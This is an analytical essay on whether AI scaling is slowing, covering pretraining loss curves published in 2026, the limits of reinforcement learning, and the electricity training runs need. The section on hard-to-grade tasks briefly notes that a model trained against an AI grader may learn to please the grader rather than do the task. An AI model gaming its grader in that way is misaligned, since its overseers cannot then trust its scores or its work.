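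The formula also applies to the comparison in The Information. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 2.002. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute and, if OpenAI chose a sensible ratio of tokens to parameters, balanced them much better. The formula therefore predicts that loss fell by 0.167 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that it would fall by 0.042, a quarter as much, from GPT-4 to a model with ten times its compute. Even if the scaling law held perfectly, anyone who expected Orion to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bound to be disappointed.

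If the tenfold larger run lowered the loss by only 0.01, the fall predicted for 1.6 times the compute, something would have gone wrong with either the run or the law. Results in between are harder to judge because the prediction depends on the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt, fitted new constants to the same experiments, and these predict a fall of 0.028 instead of 0.042. A measured fall of 0.03 would then be a clear shortfall by the original constants but slightly better than expected by the revised ones. OpenAI could settle this for its own models by fitting constants to its own smaller runs. The journalists and their readers in 2024 had no losses to compare with a prediction.

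### The loss curves of late 2026

OpenAI finally published some figures on November 22, 2026. Pachocki wrote that the company had hesitated because competitors could use them to see where it stands. The figures cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

Cotra, Denain and their fellow contributor Tom Cunningham fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it. At those rates, it fell by roughly 0.07 over about three years before the breakpoint and by nearly 0.12 in the nine months after it. They left out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

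The ratio between the two rates, about seven, is less certain than the change of direction. A pair of joined lines has four adjustable numbers, which is many for a dozen or so points. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

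As Mowshowitz reads the chart, OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a model from after the breakpoint. So loss did fall when OpenAI trained a much larger model, and its smaller successors took a long time to catch up. Products can still improve while loss stays flat. The programmer Willison (2026) counted GPT-5.2 among the models with which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up".

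Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Neither curve should be checked against the table above, because program code has a different lowest possible loss and different constants from general text. The formula also assumes a fixed training method, while OpenAI's methods have changed a good deal since 2022. The formula puts a model of GPT-4's size only 0.145 above the lowest possible loss on general text, and applying OpenAI's recent rate of improvement to that figure would wrongly imply that the gap closes in less than a year.

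### Why a plot against dates cannot settle the question

Both companies plotted loss against time. The slope of such a plot combines two quantities:

$$\text{fall per year} = (\text{fall per tenfold of compute}) \times (\text{tenfolds of compute per year})$$

The yearly fall in loss depends on both the return on a larger run and how quickly the developer enlarged its runs. A fall of 0.022 a year could mean that each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.05 and compute grew 2.8 times a year. It could also mean that a tenfold increase lowered loss by 0.10 and compute grew only 1.7 times a year. The return is twice as large in the second case, but a plot of loss over time would look the same in both.

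The break could also have occurred without any improvement in returns. If returns never changed, and OpenAI increased its pretraining compute by a factor of 1.3 a year until early 2026 and by a factor of 6.4 a year afterwards, the slope would become about seven times steeper. A growth factor of 6.4 is only a little above what Epoch AI considers normal for frontier runs. Better methods would complicate matters further, because they lower the loss without more compute.

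To fix this, Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Outsiders can't reliably draw it because they don't know how much compute each model took to train.

Even that plot would be misleading if every point came from a different training recipe. Companies overtrain small models, using up to 100 times the usual number of tokens per parameter, according to Patel and Han. For a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the replication's constants imply that training that far past the usual ratio would raise the loss by 0.022, cancelling most of the 0.028 reduction from the last tenfold increase in compute. The original constants imply an increase of under 0.003, and this disagreement is another reason to distrust the published formula at this scale. A developer that switched to smaller models to make answers cheaper might therefore appear to be getting poor returns on compute.

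Plotting performance against training compute for several models of different sizes would settle whether larger pretraining runs still help, provided all the models used the same recipe, including the text mixture, tokenizer and ratio of tokens to parameters. The slope of the curve would show how much performance improves with compute, and a second curve for a newer recipe would show how much the methods had improved. Developers must have these curves or something close to them, because they use small runs to plan large ones. A competitor could learn more from them than from anything OpenAI or Anthropic has released.

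### What could explain the break

Without that plot, the choice between explanations has to rest on indirect evidence, and Anthropic's curve is the most useful piece of it.

Anthropic's loss kept falling, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it. Neither should have happened if larger runs had stopped working in general. Both facts are therefore hard to reconcile with the possibility that the 2024 reports were right and returns were poor across the industry until something changed in 2026.

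OpenAI may instead have had trouble of its own. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, argues that this should be the default explanation. gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and had a lot of unused compute to use on a quick series of larger runs. Outside estimates put the length of a large run at three to four months, so the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for another one.

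This fits the timing well, and it isn't surprising when large runs fail. Patel and Han note that as models and computer clusters grow, gradients (the signals used to adjust each parameter) can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from years of work that included pretraining, though a company would say that about any flagship model. Part of gw's argument relies on guesses about which model is which on the chart, and gw doesn't claim to be certain.

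GPT-4.5 also complicates this account, because OpenAI did finish a much larger run during the two years when it was supposedly failing to scale. The account still holds if "failed to scale" means that OpenAI could not produce a larger model that was cheap enough to serve and build on. That is a believable description of GPT-4.5, but under that reading the problem is partly economic.

A third explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. The dates make this unlikely as the cause of the original break. If the largest runs take three to four months, the first models on the steep part of the curve must have started pretraining by about October 2025, and the research behind them is older still. Willison noticed the jump in programming ability only in models that came out late that year. OpenAI's staff may have had better models before the public did, but probably not early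 enough to help develop the methods for a run that started in the autumn. Help from AI could more easily explain why the loss kept falling steeply during the rest of 2026.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a related doubt about capability scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People credit the second speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nobody explained the first that way, because agents were then too weak. A simpler explanation would be that Anthropic scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the index provides less evidence that AI is speeding up research than people think. This can't explain the loss curves, however, because reinforcement learning hardly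 affects pretraining loss.

The much sharper bend in OpenAI's curve looks like recovery from a bad period. That wouldn't explain why the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which suggests more than one cause. The smaller speed-up that both companies share might come from AI help with research, new chips or larger data centres.

### How much of the curve is an artefact

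The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how OpenAI made its measurements. Mowshowitz, who passes on this concern, thinks it is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have made the flat part of the loss curve look flatter than it should, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer, as O’Shei (2026) also points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose the new tokens were 5% longer on code and the loss was 1.00 per token before the change. An equally good model would then score 1.05. That 0.05 increase is more than two years' improvement at the old rate, so if OpenAI made no correction, it would have hidden real progress after GPT-4. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it could not have caused the drop in 2026.

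OpenAI also admits that it had little held-out text to test on. This is less of a problem for comparing models than for scoring any one of them, because all are tested on the same passages and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. Chance errors would also tend to scatter the points, but the losses of several successive models in 2026 lie on a steep line.

A change in the training text would be more serious, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code. If the company put more code into the training mixture for its 2026 models, the loss on that test would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous choices such as the share of code in the mixture. Anthropic also tests on its own code, so its curve provides no check on this.

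Ivanov compared loss with capability in open-weight models and got much the same result whether the loss was measured on code, web text or miscellaneous training data. This makes it less likely that code is a badly unrepresentative test, although OpenAI could have changed its data mixture more sharply than the developers of open models did. The steep fall is therefore probably real, but a test on prose could well show a smaller one.

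### Whether the lower loss bought more skill

If pretraining improved several times faster in 2026, one would expect the models' abilities to have improved faster too. But two broad measures, Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR, show no such change. Techkoll summarises a possible explanation that METR's researchers published on December 5. Models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer, and progress in this can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. At OpenAI, the balance between this kind of progress and progress in pretraining has shifted over time.

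This kind of explanation would also account for the opposite mismatch in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat but Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which leaves less room for long reasoning to help.

METR's researchers hypothesize that pretraining may have produced some of the progress in 2026 that had previously come from better reasoning, while total progress continued at about the same speed. If so, a larger run would have helped, but mostly by keeping up a pace that other methods had set. The hypothesis appears in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. The indexes could also be slow to reflect improvement, because many of their component tests are ones on which the strongest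 models now get close to full marks.

### What the 2024 claim got right

The claim has held up well as a description of OpenAI. The company's base models changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the one much larger model it released in that time was too expensive for what it could do. Sutskever was right that OpenAI's pretraining results had plateaued and that researchers would look elsewhere for progress. Altman's denial was true of AI in general but misleading about his own company's pretraining.

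People who took the reports as evidence of a wall mistook a bad period at one company for a limit on the method. Anthropic's pretraining loss kept falling despite the reported disappointment with Claude 3.5 Opus, and OpenAI's began to fall steeply 15 months after the reports appeared. Some of the disappointment also came from comparing Orion with a jump too large for any tenfold increase in compute to match. Reasoning models improved so quickly in the meantime that anyone who expected AI to stall would have been wrong even before pretraining recovered.

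### The claim in 2024 and now

The 2024 claim scores 1 for named mechanism. The articles gave several causes and described a substitute, but they reported neither a loss nor a predicted loss. The claim scores 2 for paradigm scope because it covers a single stage of training. It scores 0 for timing precision because nobody said how long the plateau would last or what result would end it. It scores 1 for deployment economics because Bloomberg mentioned the size and cost of Claude 3.5 Opus.

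Someone who still believes that larger pretraining runs give poor returns now has to explain the fall of 2026, most naturally as a one-time recovery after which progress will be slow again. gw's account supports the idea of a one-time recovery but doesn't forecast what follows. The cause is plausible, because a backlog of unused methods and compute must run out at some point, but the claim includes no estimate of the backlog's size and no argument that new methods won't replace it. The claim again scores 1 for mechanism and 2 for scope. It scores 0 on the other two tests because it sets no date and doesn't compare costs with revenue.

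| Claim | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has plateaued (November 2024) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The gains of 2026 were a one-time recovery | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The timing score would be easy to improve. Someone who expects a stall could predict, for instance, that the loss on OpenAI's test will fall by less than 0.05 between November 2026 and November 2027, about a third of the recent rate. Anyone could check the prediction if OpenAI kept publishing results measured in the same way.

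## Whether reinforcement learning is reaching its limit

While OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, its models improved a great deal, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL) and the longer reasoning that RL made useful. People who say RL is now reaching its own limit may mean that it only brings out abilities the model already had, that its gains level off no matter how long training lasts, or that companies cannot keep increasing the compute they use for it. Any of these could be true without the others.

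### How a model learns from graded attempts

In each round of RL on checkable tasks, the model gets a batch of problems and writes several attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. A checking program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The training program then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The model doesn't need worked solutions, because it learns from the scores on its own attempts.

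Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 48 problems per round and 16 attempts at each. In GRPO, a common method that their starting recipe resembles, the size of the adjustment depends on an attempt's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{grade} - \text{average grade for the problem}}{\text{standard deviation of those grades}}$$

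If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A single success among 16 would have an advantage of 3.87, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

If all 16 attempts get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This almost never happens when the model solves a problem half the time, but it happens in 85% of rounds when the model solves it 1% or 99% of the time. RL therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, and old problems stop being useful as the model improves.

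### Whether RL only brings out existing ability

RL can only reward attempts that the model happens to make, so it might teach nothing new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

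$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how the ranking of two models can depend on k.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@14 | 51% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has made this model more than seven times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has stopped the model from ever finding the answer to problem B.

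Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for every benchmark and model family they tried. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

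*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same point with measurements from a smaller test. It took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after RL, and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. The base model's pass@k rose from 23.5% at one attempt to 78% at eight and 100% at 64, so RL had not made any of the 29 newly solvable.

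The main reply is that these experiments trained too briefly, or on problems too easy to show anything new. ProRL ran RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the model found solution strategies that its base model lacked. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles from similarly prolonged training. Those gains alone don't answer Yue and colleagues, who also found that RL raises average accuracy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is a more direct reply. It used artificial programming problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies, and after RL in stages, a model solved every problem in one family of them.

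*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in the same experiment. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On a 2024 mathematics competition, RL raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

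Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the model's solutions before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the solutions after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to tell whether RL taught the model those strategies. A strategy the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 72% of the time. The researchers prove that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has.

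Bringing out a rare ability can still matter as much as teaching a new one, especially on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one attempt in a million, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36%. Every step was within the base model's reach, yet no practical number of attempts would have produced the whole solution. (RL could not have started from the whole task either, since it would have found no successes to reward. It would have to begin with shorter tasks or grade the steps separately.)

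Pachocki made a milder version of the claim in November 2026, writing that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. That may well be right, but there could still be much left to harness. Yue and colleagues themselves found that six RL methods fell far short of using all their base model's abilities. They recommended longer training and tasks in which the model acts over many turns, unlike most of their test problems.

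### Whether the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL gains change with compute. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from a set of 53,000, trained on the rest, and checked the model's average success rate on the held-back problems every 100 steps. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that delivers half the total gain, and B, the slope, sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 2. It scores 40% at C_mid, 52% with twice that compute, 57.6% with four times and 59.4% with eight times. With the same ceiling but a B of 1, the model would reach only 55.6% at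 eight times the compute.

The curve predicted long runs well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then extended the run to 100,000. The later scores were close to the forecast. From repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two percentage points.

Some choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains it assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer reduces this mismatch, and in an early recipe it raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Different formulas for adjusting the parameters, larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it. A larger model had a higher ceiling too, and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

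Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Letting the model keep writing attempts while the training program updates it reduces idle time, so it approaches much the same ceiling sooner. When the researchers removed individual choices from their finished recipe, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. This was true even for some choices that had raised the ceiling in the early recipe, so the gains from separate choices can't simply be added together.

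The ceiling therefore applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it must flatten eventually, just as benchmark scores do. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems, and their experiments show that a developer who only trains for longer will get smaller and smaller gains. They didn't test where the ceiling would be if the developer also enlarged the model and added harder problems.

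A ceiling is also hard to predict from early results. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, the S-curve and a straight line that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. So a company that reports steady gains from RL, as Microsoft AI does, may be in the middle of an S-curve without knowing it.

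It is also possible to mistake a temporary plateau for a limit. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a model's accuracy appeared to level off at 30%, but it rose to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps of RL at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The first plateau came from how the researchers had trained the model.

### Whether RL compute grew only from a small base

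In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast a slowdown and gave a date for it. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. Once RL accounted for most of a training run, its compute could not grow faster than the run's total.

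The date depended on how much compute RL used at the start. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of its pretraining compute. The largest training runs used over 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much as R1's RL stage. Tenfold growth every four months would close that gap in nine months. Epoch AI allowed for a wide range of starting points and said that the growth of RL compute could slow within a year or so. Progress in reasoning might then slow too, it said, but better data or methods could prevent this.

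Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in late 2025, compares the gains from RL and inference compute using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL was half as steep, so RL would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

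The return is poor partly because RL gets very little information from each attempt. A model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single grade at the end, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

RL was still a bargain at first because it was such a small part of the total. The cost changes quickly as it catches up with pretraining:

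| RL compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. He expected that 10 or 100 times more RL would bring perhaps "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that cheap RL scaling would then end.

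The arithmetic in the table is hard to dispute, but the value Ord puts on each tenfold increase is less certain. His RL slopes come from one company and one kind of mathematics test. As support, he notes that GPT-5 matches o3 with a third of the tokens, as it should under his rule if it had ten times the RL compute. But OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 had, so the comparison cannot test the rule. His estimate that RL would need a million times more compute to equal the jump between two generations of GPT also depends on a conversion rate between training and inference compute that he calls an educated guess.

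A bigger problem is that Ord extrapolates from the methods of 2024 and 2025. Khatri and colleagues got better results from the same compute by changing the training recipe, and much better ones by starting from a larger model. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which would leave RL without stronger base models to build on. But OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply a few months later.

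### What RL added to whole models

Anthropic published figures in December 2026 that allow comparisons between models with nearly the same pretraining. oaoage lists a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. The 15.5-point difference must come mostly from what OpenAI did after pretraining, including RL and letting o1 reason at length. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The larger increase came with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model.

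o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and scored 149, a further 6.5 points. That looks like a sharp fall in returns, but the first gain came from a much larger increase in RL. OpenAI's chart covers about three tenfold increases in the training of o1, which makes roughly five points for each. By this rough measure, returns had not begun to fade by o3. The comparison is crude, because the models may differ in other ways, and on Epoch AI's index o3 leads o1 by only 4.4 points.

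The extra points also took little additional compute. If Ord's illustrative figures for RL's share are right, the step from o1 to o3 added less than a tenth to the total training compute, whereas GPT-4.5's ten-point lead over GPT-4o took about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. This supports his point that RL produced large gains for the compute used because it started small, but it doesn't show that the next tenfold increase will do the same.

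### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

A reasoning model usually writes far more before answering than its base model does. To separate the effect of this extra writing from that of better reasoning, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.6, its likely base model, on mathematics problems. When both used about the same number of tokens, the newer model did only slightly better. Most of the improvement came when it used about 30 times as many tokens. In OpenAI's inference chart, 100 times the compute added 60 percentage points. At that rate, 30 times the compute would add about 44 points.

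RL still contributed substantially. Without it, the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Later RL also made reasoning more efficient, since o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord treats this as a modest gain from ten times the RL compute. But for a developer that answers a very large number of questions, cutting the length of every answer by two thirds could save enough compute to offset a great deal of training.

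Still, a developer pays for training once, while a model that does better by writing longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses it. If longer reasoning produced most of the gains since 2024, repeating those gains the same way would make each answer many times more expensive.

### What happened to the forecasts

Epoch AI's forecast that RL compute would grow more slowly has probably come true, at least at Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes RL. If o3 used ten times R1's RL compute, and such compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, a leading model of April 2026 would have needed about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for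 RL alone, 60 times the figure McCandlish gave. Vladimir Nesov points out in reply that McCandlish's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

Epoch AI was less sure whether progress would slow too, and it has not slowed so far. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to early results on four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the three measures where progress had sped up, including Epoch AI's own index and METR's time horizon, the best fit was two straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The break dates from the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

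More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up came from AI help with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The unreleased model also has a much lower pretraining loss, so RL cannot explain all of the improvement.

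nostalgebraist's suggestion that each developer sped up once, when it began to scale RL for reasoning, allows for a less cheerful reading. If the growth of RL compute was what kept progress fast, OpenAI, which began a year before Anthropic, should have been the first to slow down, probably by 2026. No slowdown appears in the broad indexes, but OpenAI's pretraining recovered that February, just when a slowdown in RL might have begun to show.

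RL progress at OpenAI could therefore have slowed without anyone outside noticing, which would fit the METR researchers' hypothesis about 2026. A plot of skill against RL compute for a fixed base model would help settle whether it did. OpenAI published such curves for o1 and o3, without absolute amounts of compute, and Ord knew of none for other tests.

Ord's forecast is hard to grade because he allowed for a jump or two without saying how big a jump was. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 and GPT-5.2 at 152 by the end of 2025, against 150 for GPT-5, and models have advanced a long way since. McCandlish's figure suggests Ord was right to expect no enormous increase in RL compute. Ord's wider worry, that developers were losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, looks mistaken after a year in which models improved quickly with fairly modest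 training runs.

### Whether the skill spreads to tasks that are hard to grade

The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch AI's study consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, even though a program can grade it too. Developers may not have trained for its tight limits, though there were also few early results to compare with.

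Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, then tested whether the gains carried over to programming, planning, factual knowledge and general abilities. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training made it better at programming but not at everything else.

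They attribute this to RL making a model more likely to use the strategies that worked on its training problems, including on new problems that resemble them. This helps if those strategies suit the new problem, but hurts if they displace the ones the problem requires. For instance, a habit of computing an exact answer might help in physics but not in judging which of two essays is more persuasive.

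These models had 12 to 14 billion parameters and trained on one or two subjects. Leading developers use thousands of tasks, so their models should have more useful strategies to carry over. Developers can also have another model grade answers that no simple program can check, although the trained model may then learn to produce answers the grader scores highly instead of doing the task well. The question remains open mainly because the usual capability indexes contain so few hard-to-grade tasks that a model could stop improving at such work while its index score kept rising.

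### The claims on the four tests

Khatri and colleagues' curve is not in the table because they predicted the results of particular training runs, not a general stall in RL.

| Claim | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only brings out existing ability (Yue and colleagues, 2025) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Growth in RL compute must slow (Epoch AI, May 2025) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
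| Cheap RL scaling is nearly over (Ord, late 2025) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

All three claims identify something measurable, but none gives good reason to think it couldn't be replaced. Yue and colleagues and Epoch AI both describe ways around the limit, and Ord considers other uses of compute but not better RL methods. Each claim covers a single stage of training, so each scores 2 for scope.

Epoch AI scores 2 for timing because it gave both an approximate date and a growth rate. It mentions the cost of RL but does not compare it with revenue or an alternative. Ord scores 2 for economics because he compares the cost of more RL with the cost of getting the same improvement from longer answers. He scores only 1 for timing because he sets the limit at 10 to 100 times more RL than GPT-5, and OpenAI has never published how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

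## Whether electricity will cap the growth of AI

Every stage of making and using a model takes electricity, so a power shortage would slow all of them at once, whereas a shortage of text affects only pretraining. Forecasters disagree about whether the shortage will be at individual sites, none of which may be able to power the largest training runs, or across the grid, which may not be able to supply all data centres together. Some physicists claim that scaling brings such small gains for the energy it uses that further gains will require too much energy to be practical.

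### How much power one training run needs

The power for a run follows from its compute:

$$\text{chips}=\frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{rated speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{seconds}}\qquad \text{power}=\text{chips}\times\text{power per chip}$$

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives a realistic value. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, training the model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster could have performed 10²⁶ in that time, which means its utilisation was 40%.

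A newer NVIDIA chip, the GB300, is rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same precision. NVIDIA's rack specifications imply twice that speed per chip, but only for models with half their parameters set to zero. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, puts the chip's power draw, including supporting equipment, at 2.12 kilowatts. At 40% utilisation, a GB300 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10²¹ over 100 days. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 11,600 chips and 25 megawatts (MW).

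| Training compute (FLOP) | GB300 chips for 100 days | Power at 2.12 kW per chip | Power at 3.5 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 25 MW | 41 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 245 MW | 405 MW |
| 10²⁸ | 1.16 million | 2,450 MW | 4,050 MW |

The last column uses Epoch AI's more generous allowance, which multiplies a chip's own rated power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and everything else in the building. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the GB300 processes twice as fast, would halve every power figure, as would extending the run to 200 days. Newer chips would also reduce the power needed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision and the same utilisation would take about 180 MW on Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, according to the company's specifications.

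Several sites can already supply this much. In late November 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimated 1,246 MW for the computing equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and listed four other sites above 600 MW. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 could reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute of Grok 4, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP of the same length would use about a fifth of the site. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the site's computing capacity, equal to 1.475 million H100s, also implies about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a full-site run.

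*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that recent frontier training runs have used around 10²⁶ FLOP. The power available at one site is therefore not what limits their size.

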